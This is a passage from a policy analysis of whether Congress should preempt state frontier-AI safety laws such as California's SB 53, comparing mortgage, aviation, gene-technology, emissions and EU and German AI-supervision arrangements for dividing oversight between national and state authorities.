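Wagener's earlier estimate, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (May 2025), put the saving at up to $269 billion. He assumed then that AI users would be 25 per cent more productive, which raised the saving on contracts to $65 billion. He also treated AI's contribution to output as a flat $120 billion a year, which cut the extra tax to $204 billion. The total more than doubled in six months because he changed his assumptions about AI, not because he had learned more about what state laws cost. He calls the later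 figure conservative because other forecasters expect AI to add four to eight times as much output as Penn Wharton does, but those forecasts are not a reason to credit preemption with the extra output.

Cost estimates for state privacy laws depend less on guesses about growth. A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general put the initial cost of the state's first general privacy law at up to $55 billion, including about $2 million for each company with more than 500 employees. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, forecast in 2022 that fifty such laws could cost businesses outside the enacting states about $100 billion a year. Crenshaw, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cites a projected cost of over half a billion dollars for California's newer privacy rule on algorithms.

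The two Californian figures measure the cost of privacy regulation, whichever government imposes it. The cost of fragmentation is only the extra cost of complying with many state laws instead of one equally strict national law. The think tank came closer to measuring that, but it was forecasting the cost of fifty laws, most of which did not exist. Crenshaw also reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws, but that doesn't show how much those laws cost them.

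### One state's rules for everyone

When a company cannot cheaply make a different product for each state, it often follows the largest strict state's rules everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect, after the state's car exhaust standards. Even where the Constitution allows this, people in other states live under rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. California has about 12 per cent of the American population, and California, New York and Illinois together have about 21 per cent.

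Supporters of the frontier laws openly seek national influence. The Illinois act furthers a push for a state-driven national framework in place of federal regulation, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

The democratic objection is fairly weak against these particular laws, which mainly require companies to publish information that people in any state can read. It would be much stronger against a state that decided what a model may answer or whether a company may release it. Strict rules can spread beyond the state that adopts them in a way that lax rules do not. If California made a developer remove a medical feature, the company might remove it everywhere, and Texas would struggle to get it back.

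People in other states are represented in Congress, which can override California. But the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes that difficult, so the absence of a federal law doesn't show that most Americans accept California's.

The president's campaign against state AI laws may have increased the influence of the large states. CCIA counted 40 states that had enacted at least one AI law by July 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 that had done so in 2026, about halfway through the year. This suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states legislating more than the number of laws, though the fall is uncertain because the two counts may use different definitions. But the bills that failed under White House pressure were in Republican states such as Utah, which might have offered a rival to California's model.

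### What defenders of state laws reply

A company can meet different state deadlines by following the strictest one everywhere, since a report filed within 72 hours also meets a 15-day limit. Many defenders of state regulation argue that companies can handle differing state rules this way, but the approach fails when duties differ in kind, because a child-protection plan does not replace an audit. It is impossible when one state requires what another forbids. It would also let the strictest state make the rule for the whole country, which is the democratic objection to state regulation.

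States also copy one another, as New York and Illinois copied SB 53, but they do so at different times and then amend their own versions. About twenty states have general privacy laws, most of them similar to the one Virginia enacted in 2021, and several have since amended theirs in different ways. Michigan's bill likewise resembles a text that New York has since replaced.

The remaining reply is that lawmakers can learn what works by comparing different laws. For example, states passed data breach notification laws in different years, which let researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compare states with and without them. They found in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent.

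Comparing states to learn which AI rules work requires many incidents, as well as rules that affect each state separately. Catastrophes are rare, and a developer applies one safety framework to the whole country, so nobody will be able to compare the rate of AI disasters in Illinois with the rate in Ohio. States also provide less variety to learn from when they copy one another closely.

Researchers could still learn which procedures catch mistakes. Only Illinois requires annual audits, and developers there must publish a redacted copy of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The first reports could appear in 2028, unless Congress overrides the requirement first.

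## The risks of displacing state oversight

Congress could end the duplication by overriding the state laws, but the public would then depend on whatever federal rules and officials remained. Air travel, where states have almost no say over safety, suggests that this can work well. It can also go badly, as the American mortgage market before the 2008 financial crisis suggests, and researchers have unusually good data on that case.

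### How displacement can fail

Congress can override state rules before it has written national ones to replace them. In 1974 it passed a law on employee benefits, mainly to protect pensions, that also overrode state laws on employers' health plans. The law contained almost no rules about what those plans had to cover, and Congress added some only gradually over the following decades. State insurance regulators still have no power over a plan if the employer pays the medical bills itself, as most large employers do.

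A single national regulator can also become too close to the companies it supervises. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its income from fees those banks pay. A bank can choose a state charter instead, so the OCC has a financial reason to keep its banks content.

An election can change what a national regulator does. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2025 the acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, told its staff to stop nearly all work. Congress had allowed states to protect consumers more strictly than the bureau's rules do, so state consumer laws and the officials who enforce them remained in place.

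States can keep a law but lose the ability to investigate whether companies obey it. In 2005 New York's attorney general asked several national banks for lending records, because public data suggested that black and Hispanic borrowers were paying more. The OCC and a bank trade group sued to stop him, although nobody disputed that New York's ban on discrimination applied to the banks. In 2009, after the housing market had collapsed, the Supreme Court ruled that a state could sue a national bank to enforce such a law but could not demand its records in the way a supervisor would.

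Finally, a national legislature that stops states from acting has fewer examples to learn from. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, contrasts Utah's approach, which lets companies test products under lighter rules while officials watch the results, with the broader laws of Colorado and California. Congress can also copy a state's wording. According to Bullock, the House draft of June 2026 took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

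### The 2004 exemption for national banks

In 1994 Congress restricted the most expensive mortgages, but it set the thresholds so high that the law covered only about 1 per cent of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with weak credit. North Carolina passed a stricter law in 1999, and about twenty states followed. Their laws limited features that make a loan riskier for the borrower, such as prepayment penalties (fees for paying a loan off early) and balloon payments (large sums due at the end). Some also required lenders to check that borrowers could repay.

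In February 2004 the OCC exempted national banks and their subsidiaries from most of these state laws, but independent mortgage companies still had to obey them. Because the rules changed on a known date for some lenders in some states, researchers could compare those lenders with the rest.

In *The Preemption Effect*, Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010) studied about 1.1 million mortgages made between 2002 and 2006 and sold to investors. They counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind between December 2006 and December 2008. They sorted the loans into four groups by whether the lender was a national bank or an independent company and whether the state had a strong lending law, and adjusted for credit scores, debt, house prices and unemployment.

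Their calculation for fixed-rate refinancing, in which a homeowner replaces one mortgage with another, shows how the method works. Before the exemption, the odds of default on a national bank's loan were 35 per cent lower in a state with a strong law than in one without. For loans made in 2004, after the exemption, they were only 14 per cent lower. The ratio of the odds in the two kinds of state had risen from 0.653 to 0.864, or by 32 per cent. Because other things were changing in the mortgage market, the researchers used the independent companies to measure the general trend. The companies' ratio, measured against the same national bank loans, rose by 10 per cent. Dividing 1.32 by 1.10 gives 1.20, so they estimated that the exemption had raised the odds of default by 20 per cent.

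They repeated this calculation for the other kinds of loan:

| Type of loan | Loans in the sample | Estimated effect on odds of default, 2004 loans | Estimated effect, 2005–2006 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinancing, fixed rate | 185,793 | +20% | +20% |
| Refinancing, adjustable rate | 333,320 | +1% | 0% |
| Purchase, fixed rate | 139,128 | +2% | −10% |
| Purchase, adjustable rate | 409,230 | −23% | −31% |

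Ding and colleagues concluded that the exemption had led to riskier loans and more defaults. The table supports this for one type of loan, which made up about a sixth of the sample. Ding and colleagues explain the contrast by the fact that most state laws restricted refinancing more than purchases, so national banks had less to gain from the exemption when lending to buyers. That could explain an effect near zero, but not why national banks did so much better than the independent companies on adjustable-rate purchase loans. The independent companies were probably lowering their standards on those loans for other reasons. If so, they are also a less reliable measure of the general trend in refinancing.

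The evidence on risky loan features is also mixed. In states with strong laws, the share of national banks' fixed-rate refinancing loans with at least one such feature rose from 11 per cent in 2002–2003 to 29 per cent in 2005–2006. In states without such laws, it rose from 28 to 45 per cent. The researchers compared the odds of a loan having a risky feature, which increased more in the states with strong laws, but the rise in percentage points was almost the same in both groups.

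The sample leaves out loans that borrowers had repaid or defaulted on before December 2006, as the researchers acknowledge. A Columbia Law School programme for state attorneys general, whose members had an interest in the result, funded the work, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *New Study Finds that Preemption Resulted in More Defaults and Riskier Lending* (2010). The journal version, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), again finds a larger rise in default risk among exempt loans. But it describes the results as most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the 2010 report had found almost no effect.

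### How rival lenders responded

In a draft paper, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom*, Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar (2015) used more detailed data on about 7 million loans. They compared national banks with other lenders in the same county and month, so a local housing boom would affect both groups. They then checked the result against states that had no strong lending law.

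After the exemption, national banks in states with strong laws became about 15 percentage points more likely than other lenders to include a prepayment penalty. About 30 percent of all loans had one. The penalties also lasted about four months longer, and the banks' new borrowers had credit scores about 41 points lower. When the researchers included states without strong laws, the difference in credit scores fell to 10 points, and the increase in penalties shrank but remained significant.

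The researchers found that the exemption also changed the behaviour of lenders it did not cover. In counties where national banks had a large market share, their competitors began to offer more loans with low early payments, such as interest-only mortgages, which state law did not restrict. The competitors did not increase their use of prepayment penalties, which state law did restrict, so the state rules still constrained the lenders they covered. In the draft, the competitors' loans in these counties were 3.5 per cent more likely to default. The published article, *Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019), keeps the finding about competition and adds that these lenders used low introductory rates to attract borrowers.

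The harm from exempting national banks from state lending laws took years to appear. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties where national banks made many of the loans with counties where they made few. The exemption raised annual lending by about 11 per cent. In states with strong laws, it cut late payments by about 30 per cent during the boom, because people in difficulty could borrow more. It then raised them by a similar amount in the recession. An official checking the results in 2005 would have concluded that overriding the states had made borrowers safer.

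### What the banks' defenders reply

Most of the bad mortgage lending across the country had nothing to do with the exemption. In *The Economic Impact of Eliminating Preemption of State Consumer Protection Laws*, a study supported by the American Bankers Association, Mason, Kulick and Singer (2010) point out that the overwhelming majority of subprime loans came from lenders that states could still regulate. Di Maggio and colleagues estimate that the exemption explains only about 10 per cent of the growth in prepayment penalties and similar features.

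But in states with strong laws, exempt lenders' share of high-cost loans rose from 16 per cent in 2004 to 46 per cent in 2007, according to Ding and colleagues. Exempting some companies gave others a reason to become exempt. Part of the increase came from banks such as JP Morgan and HSBC switching to national charters, and from national banks buying independent mortgage companies.

Mason and colleagues also describe gains from national control. Mobile phone customers paid more in states that regulated prices, such as California and New York, until federal regulators overrode those rules in 1994. This is good evidence about price controls, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a state loses a safety rule. Their most useful source is Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor and a critic of the banks. In 2008, she and Oren Bar-Gill wrote that uniform federal regulation might well be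 more efficient, and that the problem was "the failure of federal law to offer a suitable alternative", a view both sides could accept. Congress responded in 2010 by limiting the OCC's power to override state consumer laws and creating a new federal regulator for lenders.

### From mortgages to AI

The mortgage studies are good evidence that companies use the freedom they gain when a state rule disappears, and that competitors then follow. The studies are weaker evidence about the size of any harm, even for mortgages.

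The findings apply best to state laws that restrict a product, as the mortgage laws did. Laws that require chatbot companies to protect children, or employers to test hiring software, prevent conduct that might otherwise be profitable. If Congress removed such a law without replacing it, some companies would probably stop doing what it required. Researchers could measure the effect because these products have many users and cause frequent small harms.

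Displacing frontier safety laws carries less of this risk, because companies write the rules themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing such rules in 2023, before any state required it. SB 53 doesn't forbid dangerous models, so repealing it would not make them legal. Without the law, however, a developer under pressure from a less careful rival could weaken its rules or stop publishing them, and outsiders would find that harder to notice.

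The delay in the mortgage data is more worrying for frontier AI. Four years passed between the exemption and the worst of the crisis, and the figures looked good in the meantime. If a less cautious developer went several years without an accident, its record would look the same whether its models were safe or it had been lucky.

### Why national control works for aviation

American airlines have an excellent safety record under national rules. No US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person between February 2009, when a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people, and January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67.

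Congress built the national system of aviation regulation long before courts shut the states out. Some states were already licensing pilots and aircraft when Congress gave the job to the Commerce Department in 1926. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power over everything from aircraft design to air traffic. In 1973 the Supreme Court struck down a California city's night curfew on jets, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that states could not set their own standards in any area of aviation safety. That court still let injured passengers claim damages under state law.

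By that time the FAA had tens of thousands of staff and a steady income from taxes on tickets and fuel. It can ground an aircraft or withdraw an airline's licence. The separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can publicly criticise the FAA. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, so regulators learn from thousands of errors that hurt nobody.

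This record does not prove that excluding the states made flying safer, because no states had their own aviation rules to compare. Flying also became much safer in Europe over the same decades. The FAA has made serious mistakes, too. It let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. They could disagree with the FAA because they were foreign regulators, while no American state had the power to ground the plane.

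### What Washington can require of developers in late 2026

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FAA. The closest is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models when developers agree to it. It was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. A more recent executive order called for a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release, but Bullock notes that this is also voluntary.

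The federal government has some compulsory powers, but Congress wrote them for other purposes. The Commerce Department can restrict exports, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, though Bullock calls the legal basis potentially questionable. The Federal Trade Commission can sue developers for deception if they break their published safety promises. But no federal rule requires developers to publish such promises, so a company could avoid that risk by publishing none.

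These powers let the government stop a model it already considers dangerous, but give it no information about what developers are finding in their laboratories. No federal law requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents or hire an auditor. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none has filled this gap.

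A strong federal regulator could do better than the states do now. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which satisfies SB 53 with a framework that describes its precautions only in brief, general terms. California has no realistic way to make it write a better one. In Illinois, developers will pay their own auditors, and he expects auditors to compete by being easy on their clients. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for frameworks and let CAISI license auditors and withdraw their licences. One weakness he identifies in the federal plan is that a developer might not have to act after an auditor found its precautions inadequate.

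The draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, a large sum for a small office, but the FAA spends over $20 billion a year. Congress would also have displaced state laws while the new regulator was still hiring and writing its rules, whereas in aviation the federal regulator was established first. According to Bullock, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who would have been in charge, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

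### If the 2025 moratorium had passed

If the Senate had kept the House's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, California could not now enforce SB 53, and New York and Illinois would have had little reason to pass their own versions. A developer in December 2026 would have no duty under American law to publish how it manages catastrophic risks or to report a serious incident.

Some law would have remained. People harmed by a model could still have sued for negligence, and general consumer and criminal laws would still have applied to AI companies. Federal powers over exports and deceptive practices would not have changed. American developers that sell in the European Union would still have had to comply with its AI Act, so EU officials might have received the best information about American models.

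Alvarez emphasises that the moratorium offered no federal protection in return. She also thinks ten years was far too long, since large language models did not exist ten years earlier. The Senate's later versions tied the ban to broadband money, so California might have escaped it by refusing the money, but Alvarez believes this could have risked a state's share of the whole broadband programme, not just the new funds.

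The events of 2026 suggest that a moratorium would have reduced the pressure on Congress to act, though its supporters could argue the opposite. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted federal audits and reporting duties because he wanted preemption and needed a Democrat to agree to it. If the states had already lost their powers, Trahan would have had much less to offer him.

### Secrets and a single authority

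The strongest case for national control concerns weapons. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device is dangerous, an official needs to know how such devices work, and that information is secret. A few federal agencies employ people who know it, but state regulators almost never do, and the federal government is unlikely to share it with all fifty states.

An emergency also calls for one decision. If a model could break into power grids, a governor and the president might give its developer conflicting orders, and foreign governments would not know whom to call. Bullock argues that AI could pose extremely serious security risks within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the resources to handle them. Because it cannot build an expert agency in a few months, Bullock argues that it should start now.

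These are good reasons to give the federal government sole power to test models for weapons knowledge and to block a release on security grounds. The Senate's draft bill on unsafe models would also place a duty of care on AI companies, Stan reports, but the security argument does not justify its override of state laws. A state can read a published framework or receive an incident report without holding secrets, and Congress can let developers withhold dangerous details. A state rule on hiring software has even less to do with national security.

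Secrecy also weakens the claim that a single authority would be accountable. The public can blame a regulator only if it can see what the regulator did. After the June order against Fable 5, commentators had to speculate about the administration's motives. If the only officials overseeing a developer rely on classified evidence, voters will find it hard to tell whether a decision was careful or political, or to learn that no one was overseeing the developer at all.

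## Arrangements in which both levels share oversight

A national government can do the work that needs scarce experts and secret information and still give the states a part in writing or enforcing the rules. Several countries already share oversight of a technology this way. They differ in who sets the standard, who enforces it and how they settle disagreements. Those choices largely determine whether companies still have to do the same work twice and whether some risks go unsupervised.

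### Australia's gene technology scheme

In 2001 Australia's federal government, its six states and its two mainland territories set up a joint scheme for genetically modified (GM) organisms. Federal power alone would not have covered every university, state laboratory and farmer, so each government agreed to pass a matching law. All nine laws empower one official, the Gene Technology Regulator, so a company applies to one office for one licence.

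The Commonwealth of Australia's revised *Gene Technology Agreement* (2008) divides responsibility for regulating genetically modified (GM) organisms. The Gene Technology Regulator assesses the risks to health and the environment, and no minister can direct the outcome of a case. But the Regulator must follow policy principles set by a council of nine ministers, one from each government, and must consult the states before licensing the release of a GM organism into the environment. Agencies that already regulated food, medicines and farm chemicals still decide on GM products in their own fields, after asking for the Regulator's advice.

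Each government has promised not to change its part of the law unless six of the nine agree, so four governments can block an amendment. In an emergency, the federal minister can bring a dangerous organism under the scheme after taking scientific advice and consulting the states. The council reviews that decision within six months, but the decision stands unless six governments vote to change it or the federal government withdraws it. No court can enforce the agreement. Disputes that the ministers can't settle go to the heads of government, and any government can leave with a year's notice.

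The states also kept some power over GM crops. In 2000 Tasmania declared a one-year moratorium on GM trials, which may have been unconstitutional. To end the standoff, the federal government agreed that states could opt out of GM crops on marketing grounds, according to *Commonwealth loosens control over GMOs* (2000), a page from GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. The reasoning was that some buyers pay more for non-GM grain, which a neighbour's GM seed could contaminate. Young (2002) reported in *States flex their muscles over GM-free zones* that the ministers endorsed GM-free zones as a policy principle in May 2002.

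The Regulator approved GM canola, an oilseed crop, in 2003, and every canola-growing state then banned it, according to GMWatch. A report described in LabOnline's *New report calls for end to GM moratoriums* estimated that the bans would cost Australia between A$1.5 billion and A$5.8 billion by 2015 and found little evidence that GM-free canola sold for more. GMWatch's *Markets say keep state powers over GM crop bans*, however, quoted a premium of up to A$70 a tonne from European buyers for GM-free canola. An economist who reviewed South Australia's ban for its government in 2018 estimated that it had cost the state's growers about A$33 million since 2004.

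The states themselves ended most of the bans. New South Wales and Victoria let farmers grow GM canola from 2008. Western Australia repealed its ban in October 2016 with the support of its main growers' organisations, according to the Western Australian Government. South Australia lifted its ban on the mainland in 2020, and only Tasmania and South Australia's Kangaroo Island still have one. The Regulator kept assessing every GM crop for the whole country, so the bans never left a gap in safety.

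The scheme's weakness is that it changes slowly. In 2018 state governments rejected a federal proposal to exempt several gene-editing techniques, according to GMWatch's *States reject proposal to deregulate new GM techniques* (2018), although some of the techniques became exempt the next year. A review of the whole scheme began in 2017, and in 2025 the ministers had yet to consider a revised draft bill, according to the Gene Technology Ministers' Meeting's *GTMM priorities until 2025* (2025).

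If the United States copied this design for frontier AI, every state would have the same version of the sample law, and a developer would send its reports to one office. A state could still restrict AI for reasons other than safety, for example by keeping AI tutors out of its schools. The design would remove nearly all the duplication without leaving a gap in oversight. But updating a rule would require the consent of two-thirds of the 51 governments, or 34, so the rules could take years to catch up with a new kind of model.

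### California's waiver for car emissions

The US Clean Air Act generally forbids states to set their own emission standards for new cars. California began controlling air pollution statewide a decade before the federal government did, as the U.S. District Court noted in *California v. U.S. Env't Prot. Agency*, so Congress allowed only that state to apply for a waiver. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant one unless it finds, for example, that California doesn't need the standards or that carmakers have too little time to meet them. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only without changes.

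Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, no matter how many states want stricter ones. California and the 11 other states that follow it account for 29 per cent of new vehicle sales, according to ARY News' *US automakers caught in crossfire of Trump, California EV battle*.

The arrangement depends on a federal agency's permission, which has changed with the presidency. The EPA granted an important waiver in 2013, withdrew it in 2019 under President Trump and restored it in 2022 under President Biden. In 2025 Republicans in Congress passed three resolutions, each cancelling a different waiver, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). They used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by a simple majority, without the usual 60 votes in the Senate. The best known of the Californian rules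 they blocked would have required electric vehicles to make up 35 per cent of new car sales in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2035.

The Act covers only rules, and the EPA had said for decades that waivers were not rules. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, agreed, but the Republican majority went ahead. Trump signed the resolutions on 12 June 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The lawsuit is about whether Congress could end the waivers with 51 Senate votes, since nobody disputes that it could do so with an ordinary statute.

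California Insider's *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress* reports that Judge Haywood Gilliam saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted but suggested that California's argument was legally untested. He was hearing the government's request to dismiss the case and does not appear to have ruled on it. The Congressional Review Act restricts what courts may review, which makes a completed vote hard to undo.

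California has had more success stopping a vote in Congress before it happens. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four older waivers, one from 2009. In early September Judge Beryl Howell, in Washington, blocked the move while a second lawsuit continues (Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026)). The EPA said it was considering an appeal, according to Inside Climate News' *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*.

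A waiver for frontier AI would limit the patchwork to two sets of duties. New York would have to replace its 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one, and Illinois would lose its annual audits unless California added them. If the waiver were lost, the strength of the federal standard would determine whether there was a gap in protection. For cars, the federal standard is weakening, since the EPA proposed in July 2025 to abolish its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. Congress could make the arrangement more durable by writing California's permission into the statute, leaving no agency decision for a later administration to withdraw or a simple majority in Congress to cancel.

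### The European AI Office and national authorities

The European Union has one set of rules for AI but divides their enforcement between EU and national authorities. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also supervises AI systems on the largest online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the Union's own institutions.

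Suppose an American developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, and a Spanish start-up builds a hiring tool on the same model. The EU's AI Office supervises the model and the chatbot, and a Spanish authority supervises the hiring tool. A July 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for cases like the chatbot, including when one company makes the model and another in the same group makes the system (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). National authorities remain responsible for some exceptions (AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

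The Spanish authority might need information about the American model to judge the hiring tool. Under the original 2024 text, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces, a national authority that can't get such information can ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days. If one country orders a system off its market and another objects within three months, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. Its decision applies in every member state, so the same product should not stay banned in Spain and legal in France.

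This division reduces duplication well because each system normally has one supervisor and there is a body to settle disputes, but it has gaps in staffing and timing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The Union has also postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, which include hiring software, until 2 December 2027, so the Spanish authority will have little to enforce against the hiring tool before then.

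### Germany's sixteen supervisors

Each EU member state chooses its own national authorities to supervise AI, and in Germany that choice reopened the question of how to divide powers between the federal government and the Länder (states). A government draft of September 2025 named the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks, as the supervisor of nearly all AI, including AI that the Länder use in their schools and police forces.

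In the DSK's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the data protection authorities of the federation and the Länder objected to Germany's draft law implementing the EU AI Act. They already check how the police handle personal data, and they argued that a second supervisor for the same systems would add paperwork. They also argued that the draft was unconstitutional, because the federal government had relied on its power over the economy and a police force that uses AI for its own work is not taking part in a market. The dispute was about which area of law applied, since the same software can fall under economic law or police law depending on who uses it.

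The final law, in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), took effect on 29 July 2026. It divides supervision as follows:

| AI system | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| Systems that no other row covers | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a toy or medical device | The product's existing federal or Land regulator |
| Used by banks or insurers directly in their financial business | Usually BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
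| High-risk systems for policing, borders, courts or elections, outside Land bodies | An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Used by a Land's own public bodies, such as its schools and police | An authority that the Land chooses |
| Used by media companies for journalism or advertising | An authority that the Land chooses |

The data protection authorities got what they argued for on the Länder but failed to become the federal supervisors of police and border systems. A chamber made up of the Bundesnetzagentur's president and vice-presidents supervises those systems. A Land can still choose its data protection authority to supervise the Land's own public bodies.

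The Bundesrat, the chamber of Parliament that represents the Länder, then asked in March 2026 for permission to transfer some of this supervision to a federal agency by treaty. It gave the example of tax software that one Land writes and all 16 use, which up to 16 authorities might assess separately. The federal government replied, in the Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026), that the constitution forbids mixed federal and Land administration. The new federal coordination centre can therefore advise Land authorities but not decide for them. The government promised to consider the treaty and the tax proposal, but the final division of supervision includes neither. The government estimated the cost to the Länder at about €33 million a year.

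A Bundesrat committee wanted to renegotiate the law because it feared fragmented supervision (Bundesrat, *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2026), but the full chamber let it pass in July. The industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) also warned that a company selling a product to schools across Germany might have to deal with 16 authorities.

The German system is weakest at handling disagreements between authorities. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) points out that the law contains no binding way to settle them, whereas European data protection law has a board that can decide them. The law's only deadlock rule applies when the Bundesnetzagentur thinks a federal tax office is breaking the AI Act. The agency needs the finance ministry's agreement to act, and if the two have not agreed by a deadline the agency sets, the case oddly passes to the ministry, which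 is responsible for the tax office. Germany has left few AI systems without a supervisor, but it has kept much of the duplication that the AI Act was meant to reduce.

### Canada's cooperative securities regulator

Canadian governments tried to avoid such duplication by pooling their powers in one agency. After the Supreme Court rejected a federal takeover of securities regulation in 2011, the federal government and several provinces designed a joint scheme. Each participating province would pass the same statute on everyday matters such as dealers and disclosure, while Parliament would pass a narrower one on criminal offences and risks to the whole financial system. The agency would enforce both sets of laws under a council of federal and provincial ministers.

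Quebec challenged the plan, and its Court of Appeal ruled against it in 2017. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the plan in 2018. The judges reasoned that the council could not take away a province's lawmaking power, because each legislature remained free to reject the uniform statute or change it later.

That freedom led the court to uphold the scheme, but it also made the scheme fragile. Quebec and Alberta stayed out, the participants repeatedly postponed the launch, and the organisation preparing the new regulator stopped work in March 2021. The provinces also had less to gain than it seemed, because under an existing "passport" system every province except Ontario automatically accepts many decisions made by a company's main provincial regulator.

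The securities scheme suggests that a joint regulator can fail for lack of political will even when the constitution allows it. It also suggests that Ottawa and the provinces can choose whether to develop common standards for AI together, although Pelletier argued in Policy Options that they had no choice but to do so. A passport is less ambitious and easier to start. California, New York and Illinois could each agree to accept reports filed with either of the others, without an act of Congress. A large developer would then file each summary of internal risks once instead of three times, and each state would keep its own law if the others repealed theirs.

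### When a federal report satisfies SB 53

SB 53 already contains a similar arrangement with the federal government, since a developer may report incidents under a federal standard that California's emergency office has designated. The standard can be a law, a regulation or a guidance document. The developer must first declare to the office that it intends to follow the standard. After that, violating the standard counts as violating SB 53, so California's attorney general can seek the state penalty.

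Because the clause covers guidance, California could give legal force to a federal standard that is voluntary everywhere else. If the federal government later weakened the standard below California's, the office would have to revoke the designation, and the state's own duty would apply again. No preemption clause in the congressional bills has such a safeguard.

Letting a federal standard replace California's incident-reporting rule would reduce duplication only for those reports, since the duty to publish a safety framework would remain. It could also leave California uninformed, because the federal standard need not require a report to the state. New York avoids that problem by requiring a copy. There is no federal reporting duty yet, so California's emergency office has had little to designate.

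### State attorneys general as federal enforcers

Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, the federal government would write the rules and the states could help enforce them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports developers file and to sue developers that break the rules, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Participation has to be voluntary because the Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress may not order state officials to carry out a federal programme.

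The federal penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer could owe up to $30 million for a 30-day breach, compared with $1 million for a single violation of the sample law. An attorney general in a state that had never passed a frontier safety law would have the same power as California's.

The opt-in would also reduce the danger of an inactive federal regulator, because a state could sue even if the Justice Department did not. New York's attorney general lacked comparable access to lending records when he investigated the national banks in 2005. But states could enforce only the duties set by the federal government. If a federal official accepted vague safety frameworks, the bill's preemption clause would stop states from demanding better ones. States would also not share the federal power to suspend a dangerous model.

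Several lawsuits over one breach could bring some duplication back. The federal law on children's online privacy has a rule to prevent this. State attorneys general can sue, but they must normally notify the Federal Trade Commission first, and they can't bring a case against a company while the commission's own case over the same violation is pending. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act includes no such rule. Adding one would spare developers parallel lawsuits, but it would also let a federal agency hold off state lawsuits by filing a weak case of its own.
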